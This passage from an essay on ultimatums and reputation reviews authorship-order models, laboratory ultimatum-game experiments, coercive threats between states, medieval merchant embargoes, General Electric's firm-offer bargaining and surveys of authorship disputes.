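A community can also discourage ultimatums by reducing G, the gain from a successful demand. If a field lists authors alphabetically, nobody can move up the list by threatening to block the paper. *The evolution of scientific credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2026) compares such fixed orders with orders that reflect each author's contribution. It models two researchers and focuses mainly on a fixed order that puts the junior one first.

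A fixed order doesn't remove the prize entirely, because readers may still give the first author too much credit. In one of the main examples, there is a 10 per cent chance that the first author gets all the credit. The researchers can also disagree about which rule to follow. If the junior one insists on the fixed order and the senior one on order by contribution, they don't work together. But this dispute comes before they start, so neither loses a year of work.

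Handfield and Zollman find that fixed orders usually cause more collaborations to fail. In their second model, two researchers learn how much each contributed and then decide whether to publish together or separately. Suppose readers expect equal contributions, and publishing together adds 5 per cent to the value of the work. Ignoring readers' biases, each researcher gets credit of 0.525 under a fixed order. Someone who did 60 per cent of the work would get 0.6 by publishing alone, so they leave.

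Listing authors by contribution gives the main contributor more credit, but it can give the second author too little. If readers assume that the first author did 65 per cent of the work, the second author gets only about 0.37 in credit, and a second author who did 45 per cent would rather publish alone. Order by contribution still led to fewer failures than fixed orders in most of the cases that Handfield and Zollman examined. Fixed orders did slightly better in some cases where readers expected very unequal contributions.

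These results don't carry over directly to authors who can block a paper. Handfield and Zollman's researchers can each publish their own part, so if they break up they lose only the extra value of working together. When a breakup leaves everyone with nothing, a resentful main contributor has much more reason to stay, and the case for a fixed order is stronger. Researchers could still argue about other things, such as who should be an author. Handfield and Zollman also acknowledge that larger teams find it harder to agree on who contributed what, which favours a fixed order as the less contentious choice.

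Lazebnik and colleagues suggest agreeing on author order in a contract at the start of a project, or having journals publish what each author did. Contracts are hard to enforce across institutions and countries, powerful authors may dictate the terms, and research often takes an unexpected direction. Published statements don't settle disputes over the order, but they make it matter less if readers pay attention to them. Handfield and Zollman (2025) warned in an early version of their article that compulsory statements could become a formality unless someone enforces them.

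## Experiments with people

People in a laboratory bring their own sense of fairness, get angry and make mistakes, whereas the agents in the simulations follow rules or training that somebody else chose. Experiments can therefore test whether reputation affects how people bargain, although the stakes are small and the relationships end within a couple of hours. Responders generally refuse more low offers when a refusal could improve later offers, but it is much less clear that they gain by doing so.

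### The same partner or a new one each time

The simplest way to let people build reputations is to have them play the same opponent repeatedly, as Slembeck (1999) did with the ultimatum game in *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*. Players bargained more competitively and failed to agree more often than when they met a new opponent each round. Slembeck also found a significant number of "tough" players, whom earlier experiments with changing partners had not revealed. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *Reasons for Conflict*, likewise found that people invest in a reputation for being tough bargainers.

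When both players know each other's plans, no deal needs to fail. Slembeck's pairs behaved more like Abreu and Gul's players, who each hold out hoping the other will give in first. But anger could also build up in a fixed pair and cause refusals that aren't attempts to get better offers later.

In *The Effect of Impression Formation on Rejection in the Ultimatum Game*, Tham and two colleagues (2021) separated the wish to punish a partner from the wish to get better offers later. They told 199 people in Japan that they would play ten rounds with another participant, but the partner was a computer program that offered 200 of 1,000 coins in at least eight rounds. Half of the responders believed that their partner chose each offer in turn. The other half believed that the partner had fixed all ten offers in advance, so refusing could punish the partner but couldn't change later offers.

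Responders who thought they could influence later offers refused more often. When their partner was always unfair, they refused about 70 per cent of offers, compared with about 50 per cent for the other responders, according to a rough calculation from the fitted statistical model. They also agreed more strongly that they had refused to prevent further unfair offers, while the two groups gave similar ratings to retaliation as a motive.

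Refusing cost these people very little. They received a 15-yen bonus for collecting more than 1,599 coins, and accepting eight unfair offers was enough to earn it. Someone who faced ten unfair offers could refuse two and lose nothing. So the experiment is better evidence that people have this motive than of how much they would pay to act on it.

Bargaining can be surprisingly peaceful when partners change. In *Learning (not) to yield* (Avrahami, Güth and colleagues, 2013), 128 students worked in pairs to divide 10 points in each of 100 rounds. They were randomly re-paired every round within groups of four proposers and four responders. Each responder named a minimum while the proposer named an offer, and then both saw the two numbers.

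Proposers offered 4.97 points on average and responders demanded 4.79. Play moved towards even splits and departed from them only briefly near the end. Of the 128 students, 48 offered or demanded half throughout.

Avrahami and colleagues attribute the movement to regret. Suppose a proposer offers 3 and the responder demands 5. The proposer could have earned 5 by offering more, while the responder could have earned only 3 by demanding less. The proposer therefore has more to regret and is more likely to give way. Regret predicted how players changed their behaviour, especially for proposers.

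In half of the groups, players also saw the median offer and the median demand among the other pairs. Avrahami and colleagues thought this might encourage people to posture or help them agree sooner, but it made no significant difference. The figures described the group as a whole, so they couldn't give any individual a reputation.

These results don't show that strangers always bargain more peacefully than fixed partners. The students in Avrahami and colleagues' experiment had all played ultimatum games before, and proposers learned each responder's exact minimum. In the ordinary game, proposers learn from a refusal only that the offer was too low.

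### Rejections that proposers can't see

A responder who will never meet the same proposer again can still influence how that proposer treats others. *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999) tested whether responders use this influence. In the experiment, 192 people in Jerusalem and Bonn played eight rounds, always with a new partner. The proposer chose between an equal split of 10 points and an 8–2 split, and the responder could reject only the 8–2 split.

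In six sessions, proposers saw each answer immediately. In the other six, they saw only a question mark and learned their total earnings at the end. Responders in these sessions couldn't influence later offers by rejecting 2 points, so their rejections measure how much people dislike unfair treatment. When the answer is visible, a rejection may also lead the proposer to offer the next responder more. Responders can therefore gain a reputation for toughness as a group, even though no individual responder gains one.

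Responders rejected 40.6 per cent of unequal offers when proposers could see their answer and 22.5 per cent when proposers couldn't. So more than half of the rejections that proposers saw would probably have happened even if they had been hidden.

The evidence for the difference is weaker than it looks, because there were only six sessions of each kind and results varied widely between them. The 1999 version of the study reports a p-value of 0.051. A later version, *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 2002), reports 0.090, which is the value calculated from the printed session figures. If visibility made no difference, a pattern at least this strong in the expected direction would therefore occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

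Responders might also enjoy punishing someone who notices. Abbink and colleagues test this in the 2002 version by looking at the final rounds. The pleasure of punishing should last to the end, but a group's reputation is worthless once there are no more offers to improve. Across all the visible sessions, the rejection rate fell from 39.8 per cent in the first four rounds to 29.1 per cent in the last four. In the hidden sessions it fell only from 24.2 to 21.4 per cent, and the gap between visible and hidden sessions nearly vanished in the last two rounds. Abbink and colleagues conclude that responders were building a reputation.

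However, much of this narrowing comes from pooling the sessions. In the toughest session, responders rejected 80 per cent of unequal offers, and proposers soon stopped making many of them. That session therefore contributed few offers to the later totals, which gave more weight to sessions with lenient responders. If every session counts equally, the rejection rate falls from 43 to 38 per cent when visible and from 25 to 21 per cent when hidden. The gap barely changes, so people may have enjoyed being seen to punish after all.

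After a rejection, proposers switched to an equal offer in the next round 44 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent after an acceptance. But 46 per cent of equal offers were followed by an unequal one, so the change often didn't last.

Rejections also gained other responders less than the rejecting responder lost. A responder who rejected an offer gave up 2 points. The rejection made an equal offer to the next responder 33 percentage points more likely, which was worth about 1 point to someone who would otherwise have accepted 2. The effect on later rounds was too weak to make up the difference.

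Responders as a group could still gain if they rejected often enough. The table shows the six visible sessions, with average earnings per round calculated from the rates of rejections and equal offers.

| Unequal offers rejected | Share of offers that were equal | Responders' average points | Proposers' average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 22% | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 22% | 2.0 | 4.8 |
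| 44% | 28% | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 44% | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 77% | 3.9 | 4.2 |

A proposer earns 5 from an equal offer and 8 from an unequal one that is accepted, so unequal offers earn more on average as long as responders reject fewer than 37.5 per cent of them. Responders did worst when their rejection rate was near that threshold, where they lost earnings through many rejections without changing proposers' behaviour much. This pattern suggests that rejecting unequal offers occasionally can leave responders worse off than never rejecting them, though six sessions are too few to establish it firmly.

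Proposers also made fewer equal offers when they could see responders' answers (36 per cent) than when they couldn't (50 per cent). The difference was there in the first round (50 against 71 per cent), before anyone could have learned from earlier rounds. Abbink and colleagues suggest that proposers who expect to see the answer try a low offer to find out what responders will tolerate, while the others make safer offers. The same could happen with ultimatums in longer relationships, where an early demand is an easy way to learn how much a partner will accept.

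### When the next partner hears about the offer

The responders in Abbink and colleagues' experiment didn't know how a proposer had treated earlier partners. In *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2019) tested whether proposers treat people better when others will hear about it. They divided 240 students into groups of three. Person A first shared 100 units with Person B. Person C then decided how many of another 100 units to send to A. The experimenters tripled whatever C sent, and A chose how much to return.

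In half of the groups, everyone knew that C would see B's ratings of A before deciding. Wu and colleagues also let some B players reject A's offer, as in the ultimatum game, while others had to accept whatever they got, as in the dictator game.

Proposers gave an average of 53 units when responders could gossip and 43 when they couldn't. Letting responders reject offers raised the average from 45 to 52, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only one of the 40 responders who could reject an offer did so. With gossip, a harsh proposal hurts the proposer even if the responder accepts it (A in the earlier rule).

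The effect of gossip didn't differ significantly between the two games. However, each of the four versions had only 20 groups, and Wu and colleagues didn't assign people to the versions at random. Students in the ultimatum game offered about half on average, so the experiment provides little evidence of how gossip would affect someone determined to make an extreme demand.

C's behaviour suggests a limit on what a proposer can gain from a good record. Without gossip, C sent 79 units to people who had played the ultimatum game and 62 to those who had played the dictator game. With gossip, C sent 58 units to the ultimatum players and 74 to the dictators. The ultimatum players were also less trustworthy than the dictators when there was gossip, returning 23 per cent of what they received compared with 39 per cent.

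Perhaps people give less credit for a fair offer if the proposer had reason to fear a refusal. B's ratings were indeed less correlated with A's generosity in the ultimatum game (0.42) than in the dictator game (0.66). If so, a person who makes fair offers only because partners can refuse them may not earn much trust elsewhere.

### Fighting the first challenger

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, tested the chain-store theory at Princeton. One player, the defender, faced either four or eight challengers, one at a time. Each challenger chose whether to enter after seeing how the defender had treated earlier ones. Challengers also knew there was a one in three chance that the defender always earned more by fighting.

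An ordinary defender earned 300 points if the challenger stayed out, 160 for sharing and 70 for fighting. Fighting therefore earned 90 points less than sharing, while deterring one later challenger earned 140 more than sharing with them.

In theory, an ordinary defender facing eight challengers should always fight any of the first three who enter, so those three should stay out. With four challengers, a reputation is worth less, so an ordinary defender should sometimes share from the start, and about 36 per cent of challengers should enter as long as the defender has never backed down.

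The players behaved quite differently. Most ordinary defenders gave way to the first challenger, whether they faced four challengers or eight. They were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first of eight than the first of four. First challengers usually entered, and did so more than 80 per cent of the time in the four-challenger game.

Reputations became important later in each sequence. Defenders who hadn't yet backed down fought the middle challengers more often, and many fought even the second-to-last one, when fighting was no longer worthwhile. From the third challenger onwards, people tended to stay away from defenders who had never backed down and were much more willing to challenge those who had.

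Most defenders who fought probably did so to deter later challengers. In Tingley and Walter's single-round version, ordinary defenders chose to fight only 8 per cent of the time.

Some players seem not to have understood the value of a reputation. One advised others to "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." Everyone played the whole sequence four times, and with experience defenders became more willing to fight early challengers. But in the final repetition, about half of the ordinary defenders facing eight challengers still gave way to the first one. People may therefore need practice before the value of a reputation makes them tougher, and doubling the number of future opponents may not change their behaviour much.

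### Announcing a limit in advance

A negotiator can make a threat credible without relying on reputation by removing the option of backing down. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) studied this in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* with 288 participants in Germany, who divided 12 euros with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

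One group played the ordinary game. In a second group, responders could first announce a minimum that they could not later lower. In a third, both players could commit this way at the same time. When only the responder can commit, a selfish responder should commit to 10 euros, because the proposer can do no better than accept the remaining 2. This prediction resembles Akdeniz and van Veelen's evolutionary model, in which responders take nearly everything once proposers always know their thresholds.

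No responder committed to 10 euros. Most asked for about 6, an even split. Proposers in the ordinary game were greedier. Seven of them tried to keep 10 euros or more, 39 times in total. In the third group, nearly all players on both sides eventually committed to 5 or 6 euros.

Commitments helped responders and cost proposers almost nothing. By the end, responders earned about 6 euros a round if they could commit and 3.60 if they couldn't. Proposers earned roughly 6 euros whether nobody, only responders, or both players could commit, because commitments prevented failed deals. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game when only responders could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could.

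Players became tougher in both experiments, but Slembeck's had more conflict and Chlaß and Miettinen's had less. The likely reason is that Chlaß and Miettinen's proposers knew the responder's minimum before making an offer and knew it was final. A responder who relies on reputation may have to reject several offers before proposers believe the minimum is real.

The reason responders were so moderate is less obvious. Chlaß and Miettinen think that responders held back because a greedy commitment might provoke proposers into spoiling the deal. They also find signs that people cared about leaving each other a fair range of choices. A general taste for equal splits doesn't explain the moderation, since proposers in the ordinary game took more than half.

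People can learn to be stubborn from those around them, as participants did in Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's test of Abreu and Gul's theory. But responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment didn't make extreme demands, even though doing so would have been safe if proposers were selfish. A model that assumes people always fully exploit a credible threat may therefore predict harsher ultimatums than people make.

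### Choosing whom to bargain with

In all these experiments, the organisers decide who meets whom. In *The Social Ultimatum Game*, by Chang, Levinboim and Maheswaran, each player instead chooses whom to make an offer to in every round, and knows only what has happened in their own dealings. The researchers tested the game on computer agents to prepare for experiments with people, so their results are predictions about human behaviour.

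In the main simulations, six agents each began with a standard of fairness of 5 units out of 10. Occasionally an agent tested a randomly chosen partner with an offer of 4. Agents adjusted their standards towards the offers they received, including those they refused. If each offer moved an agent's standard 30 per cent of the way towards it, seven consecutive offers of 4 would lower the standard from 5 to about 4.1, and the agent would then accept 4.

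Standards stayed high when agents adjusted slowly and rarely tested one another. In a sample run, five agents favoured partners who had made them offers. Four formed two lasting pairs, while the fifth received mostly test offers and gradually accepted less. One newcomer who began by offering 1 unit to everyone could undermine fairness in the whole group.

If people behave similarly, an isolated worker may come to accept harsh terms because they see few fair ones. The game is less suited to testing whether people abandon partners who make ultimatums, because proposers choose whom to approach, and responders can refuse an offer but can't stop the same proposer from making another.

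### Backing down after a refusal

Some experiments let players retreat. Chlaß and Miettinen describe one by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders announced a minimum and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the threat credible, but many responders chose a lower penalty. In *Ultimatum Concession Bargaining*, Felli, Güth and colleagues let proposers raise their offers and responders lower their minimums in steps.

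These designs are closer to real disputes, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment, players choose how much money they would lose by backing down. The loss from a damaged reputation depends instead on what later partners learn and how they react.

A small change to Abbink and colleagues' game would test this directly. Suppose an equal split is already in place and the proposer may demand 8 of the 10 points. If the responder refuses, the proposer can either return to the equal split or leave both players with nothing. If later partners won't hear about it, a selfish proposer has good reason to make the demand, because he loses nothing by withdrawing it.

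The experimenter could then vary which parts of a proposer's record later partners see. If partners saw only the deals the proposer had destroyed, the earlier rule predicts that proposers would stop insisting on their demands but keep making them, as Bengal and Lazebnik's simulated researchers did. If partners saw every demand and treated the proposer worse for making them, demands should also become rarer.

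People might not follow this prediction as closely as the simulated researchers did. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, responders gave up 2 points to deny an unfair proposer 8 about a quarter of the time, even when nobody could learn from the rejection. A proposer who insisted in the new game would give up 5 points to deny the responder 5, which is a much worse trade, but some angry or embarrassed people might do it anyway. Others might be too ashamed to make the demand.

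We would still learn little from such an experiment about reputations that last for decades. Avrahami and colleagues ran 100 rounds in about an hour and a half, with only eight people in each group. Tingley and Walter's players could start again with a clean record after each sequence, and they still needed several attempts to learn when being tough helped them. By contrast, a researcher who misjudges an ultimatum has to keep working with the same colleagues.

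## Threats in diplomacy, trade, labour and science

Outside the laboratory, a threat can start a war or ruin a career, and the parties may deal with each other for decades. But if a supplier decides against an ultimatum because other customers would hear about it, nobody records the decision.

Suppose 100 suppliers could each gain from an ultimatum if only the present contract counted. Sixty don't issue one because they want to protect their reputations. The other 40 do, and 30 of them get what they demand. A historian would find 40 ultimatums, 75 per cent of them successful, and might conclude that reputation deters nobody. The 40 may also have had better odds or more tolerant customers than the 60, so the historian couldn't infer from their results how the 60 would have fared.

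### Why strong states' threats often fail

Political scientists have compiled detailed records of threats of war. Such threats differ somewhat from a threat to block a paper, because war destroys only part of what the two sides could have shared and the winner may take the rest.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force. It excludes threats to defend existing arrangements, threats between countries already at war, and demands that a government only hinted at. Targets complied in full in 41 per cent of cases.

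| Threats compared | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spends more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spends less | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| Challenger has no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger mobilises troops or displays force | 162 | 50% |
| Challenger does neither | 48 | 13% |
| Challenger is a democracy | 65 | 40% |
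| Challenger is not a democracy | 145 | 42% |

Democracies did no better than other states, although some theories predict that their threats are more credible because voters punish leaders who back down. More puzzlingly, stronger challengers did worse.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) offers an explanation based on the target's reputation. Suppose a country would lose 12 by giving up an island and 20 by fighting for it. If nothing else is at stake, it gives up the island. But if it sees an 80 per cent chance that yielding will bring a second demand just as costly, yielding costs 12 + 0.8 × 12 = 21.6, so it prefers to fight. A challenger who understands this can ask for a little less or offer something in return. If each demand costs the target only 11, yielding costs 19.8, less than the cost of fighting. Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate the target's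 concern for its reputation, so they don't reduce their demands or compensate the target enough.

His main illustration is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland, which Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* also describes. Stalin demanded a naval base, several islands and a new border, mainly to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Finland eventually gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

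A single crisis can't show how often targets resist because they fear later demands, so Sechser (2018) tested the idea on more than 200 threats in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*. If this fear drives resistance, targets should yield more readily to a challenger who can't make later demands. Challengers whose circumstances limited their ability to make future threats did succeed more often. The chain-store model makes a similar prediction, because a reputation has little value when few towns remain.

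Strong states may also fail more often because they demand more, as Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Suppose a target holds territory worth 100, and the challenger would win a war for it with probability 0.6. War would cost the target between 0 and 40, and the challenger considers every amount in that range equally likely. The target yields if the demand is no more than 60 plus its own cost of war.

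If war would cost the challenger 20, its best demand is 70, and the target yields 75 per cent of the time. If a stronger army reduces the challenger's cost to 4, its best demand rises to 78, and the target yields only 55 per cent of the time. Neither side in this example cares about reputation, so the poor record of strong states doesn't by itself support the theory in *Goliath's Curse*. The 2018 test is better evidence, although challengers who can't make later threats may also demand less.

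Weak states that threaten stronger ones are probably unusual too. A government facing a larger army has little reason to threaten it unless it has some other advantage, such as caring far more about the territory, and that advantage would make the threat more likely to succeed. The political science blog Duck of Minerva objected that the data, taken at face value, make military weakness "a key asset in coercive diplomacy".

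The challenger's reputation may matter as much as the target's. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a target has no reason to yield if it expects punishment or new demands anyway. Military power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less believable. They support the argument with a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China. If they are right, a state that follows every successful ultimatum with another will make its later ones less effective.

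### Whether states remember who backed down

These explanations assume that governments judge one another by past conduct, which several scholars deny. Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances rather than character. Daryl Press found no evidence that Nazi leaders in the 1930s or American officials during the Cold War predicted their opponents' behaviour from earlier retreats.

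Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that these scholars looked for reputation at the wrong time. Once a crisis has begun, leaders focus on new information because they have already taken the past into account. Before invading the Falkland Islands in 1982, Argentina's leaders concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that it wouldn't fight for a colony. A historian who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct sign of that reasoning.

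Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo instead compared pairs of states year by year from 1816 to 2001, including years without a dispute. This partly solves the problem of deterred threats, because a state that nobody dares to challenge still appears in the data. They controlled for military strength, distance, alliances and the number of disputes each state had recently been in.

A country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't yielded for ten years. The increase was still about 60 per cent when the state to which the country had yielded was left out, which is the most direct estimate of reputational spillover between states in this debate. A reputation for resolve also helped. Countries with no military victory in the past ten years were 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than those that had won one the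 year before.

Countries' reputations persisted after a change of leader and carried over more strongly between similar disputes. A country that had backed down over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while backing down over other matters had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect on territorial challenges.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), objected that these figures measure who won and lost, not what anyone believed about a country's resolve. A country that is good at winning disputes may simply be a bad target. This objection is weaker because Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo account for military strength, and because one version of the analysis removes all lasting differences between pairs of states. But a temporary weakness, such as turmoil at home, could still make a country both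 yield and attract challengers.

Pfundstein Chamberlain also found that the United States carried out every such threat it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007, yet most of its threats since the Cold War have failed. By this account, Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003 but doubted that the United States would accept the losses and expense of overthrowing him. A record of carrying out threats can make a new one believable, but the target must also expect the punishment to be worse than giving in.

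Even a state that worries about its reputation may sometimes benefit from yielding. Treisman (2004) used a series of models to show that a state with limited resources may need to appease one challenger to be able to resist the others. The store in the chain-store game doesn't face this problem, because a price war in one town doesn't reduce its ability to fight in the next.

### Merchants who stayed away together

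Medieval merchants who traded abroad depended on rulers who could rob them. Their best defence was to threaten to trade elsewhere, which would hurt both sides. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses a repeated-game model and historical evidence to explain why merchants needed guilds to make this threat work.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a ruler earns 20n − n² a year from n visiting merchants, because each additional merchant brings in less new business than the one before. Ten merchants bring in the most, 100 a year. The ruler now seizes goods worth 15 from one of them. If only the victim stays away, annual income falls to 99. With δ = 0.9, the present value of losing 1 a year is 9, so the theft is profitable. If all ten stay away, the present value of the loss rises to 900.

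The victim alone can't deter the ruler because the city has plenty of other merchants. But a boycott gives each merchant a reason to break it. When nobody else is trading, the first merchant to return is worth 19 a year to the ruler, who can afford to offer generous terms. The merchant can also trust the offer because, even if the ruler keeps only 9 of the 19, that income is worth 81 in the long run, far more than the 15 from another theft.

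Greif and colleagues concluded that a guild had to make its own members respect an embargo. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, changed the guilds' strategies in the model, citing historical evidence. In their version, a guild must be able to restrict its membership but does not need to be able to punish members who trade during an embargo.

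Either way, merchants had to act together as well as learn of the theft. Many models of community enforcement concentrate on how information spreads, but even if every merchant knew what the ruler had done, each could still keep trading with the ruler. Scientists who all need the same laboratory head's microscope face the same problem.

An embargo is also an ultimatum, and merchants could use it to demand more than safety. Some historians argue that guilds used their power to obtain trading monopolies, which moved part of the gains from rulers to merchants without increasing the total.

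Surviving records can show how merchants organised embargoes, but the theory is mostly about thefts that rulers decided not to commit. Trade expanded in the same period, as the theory predicts, but growing trade could also have given merchants the money and contacts to form guilds.

### General Electric's firm offer

Between the late 1940s and the 1960s, General Electric (GE) made take-it-or-leave-it offers to the same unions in one contract after another. A federal appeals court opinion, *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. General Electric Company, Respondent* (Kaufman, 1969), traces the policy to a 1946 strike that forced GE into a settlement it later called a "debacle".

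Lemuel Boulware, a vice president, then proposed a new approach. GE asked local managers what workers wanted, calculated what it could afford and advertised the result to employees and the public as a fair and firm offer. The company would consider facts it had overlooked but wouldn't change the offer merely because a union disagreed.

GE could hold out with little loss because its workforce was divided. In 1960 it had about 250,000 employees, fewer than half of them in unions. The largest union, the International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers (IUE), represented 70,000 workers, and about 100 other unions and bargaining agents dealt with GE separately. GE also had many managers and supervisors who could work during a strike.

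Giving way to the IUE would have been expensive for GE, because it offered nearly the same terms to everyone, including workers without a union. An extra dollar for each IUE worker would have cost about $70,000, but extending it to all GE employees would have brought the total to about $250,000. A concession would also have encouraged the other unions to hold out.

GE's publicity made backing down more embarrassing, as a public threat does for a political leader. In September 1960 the IUE suggested moving some of the money GE had already offered into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost. The company's chief negotiator replied that "we would look ridiculous" if the offer changed so late.

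The IUE went on strike in October 1960 and gave in after about three weeks. Once the union was clearly about to surrender, GE agreed to a change in the retraining plan that it had previously refused. GE seems to have cared less about the plan than about not being seen to yield under pressure. In the earlier rule for when an ultimatum is worthwhile, the full loss from withdrawing (W) was high, and insisting lowered D by protecting GE in later negotiations.

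The unions' resentment alone didn't end the policy, because they couldn't take their members to another company. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labour law. In *General Electric Company* (1964), the NLRB found that GE had failed to bargain in good faith, both in particular actions and in its overall approach. The appeals court upheld this in October 1969, ruling that an employer may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about its firmness that it can no longer change its position. By then nine years had passed since the strike, and GE had signed two more contracts with the union.

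Meanwhile, the unions had begun to act together. According to VanHofwegen, in *General Electric Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*, the IUE formed a bargaining committee with seven other unions in 1966. GE resisted, and an opinion by Judge Feinberg (1969) describes the company walking out of a meeting that spring. In the month of the 1969 appeals court ruling, a coalition of unions began a strike that lasted more than three months, and GE improved its offer to end the strike. Because the ruling and the strike came so close together, we can't tell from this case which did more to end the policy.

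The case also doesn't show how well firm offers work in general, because a company whose unions quietly accept such offers is unlikely to appear in a court record. The unions' surrender in 1960 doesn't prove that the policy saved GE money, because it is hard to know what the company would have paid if it had haggled.

### Disputes over authorship

The best evidence on researchers comes from a 2022 survey about disagreements over who should be an author and in what order. *Authorship Conflicts in Academia* (Savchenko and Rosenfeld, 2023) reports 752 responses from academics in 93 countries and 41 fields.

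| Experience at any point in a career | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with a master's advisor | 10.5% |
| Disagreement with a PhD advisor | 16.3% |
| Disagreement with a peer | 48.9% |
| Demanded more credit than first assigned | 53.1% |
| Met a peer who demanded more credit than deserved | 52.9% |

The last figure can't be right if the survey's detailed tables are correct. Those tables cover 676 people, of whom 308, or 46 per cent, had met such a peer. Even if the other 76 respondents had all met one, the total would be only 51 per cent.

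Only about one in 20 people invited replied. Those who had been in a dispute may have been keener to answer, which would make the rates too high. People who left research after a dispute are also missing, which would make the rates too low.

These rates also cover whole careers. Among people who had first published three to five years earlier, 24 per cent had disagreed with a peer, compared with 72 per cent of those who had first published more than 20 years earlier. Older researchers have had more time to get into a dispute, so the difference doesn't show that they are more quarrelsome.

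Savchenko and Rosenfeld asked about disagreements and demands for more credit, but not whether anyone had threatened to block a paper. Neither a disagreement nor a demand for more credit is an ultimatum. Of the people who had never had a disagreement with a peer, 42 per cent had demanded more credit, and many of them may have simply asked and received it.

Even so, the survey is a rough check on Bengal and Lazebnik's simulated researchers, who issued ultimatums on about 30 per cent of their papers. At that rate, 97 per cent of researchers would issue at least one in their first ten papers. In the survey, 64 per cent of people with ten or more co-authored papers had at some point demanded more credit, with or without a threat. If they had all written exactly ten papers and were equally likely to make demands, they would have made a demand on about one paper in ten. The rate would be lower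 if they had written more papers, and higher if a few people made most of the demands. Real ultimatums are therefore probably much rarer than simulated ones, but we can't tell from the survey whether reputation is the reason. Researchers may also be embarrassed to make threats or feel that their place on the author list is fair.

A better survey would ask which demands people considered but dropped, and why. It would also ask whether anyone threatened to withhold consent, what happened after a refusal and whether later co-authors knew. These questions matter most for junior researchers. The present survey records no disagreement when a doctoral student wanted to be first author but kept quiet because the advisor would be writing references for years.
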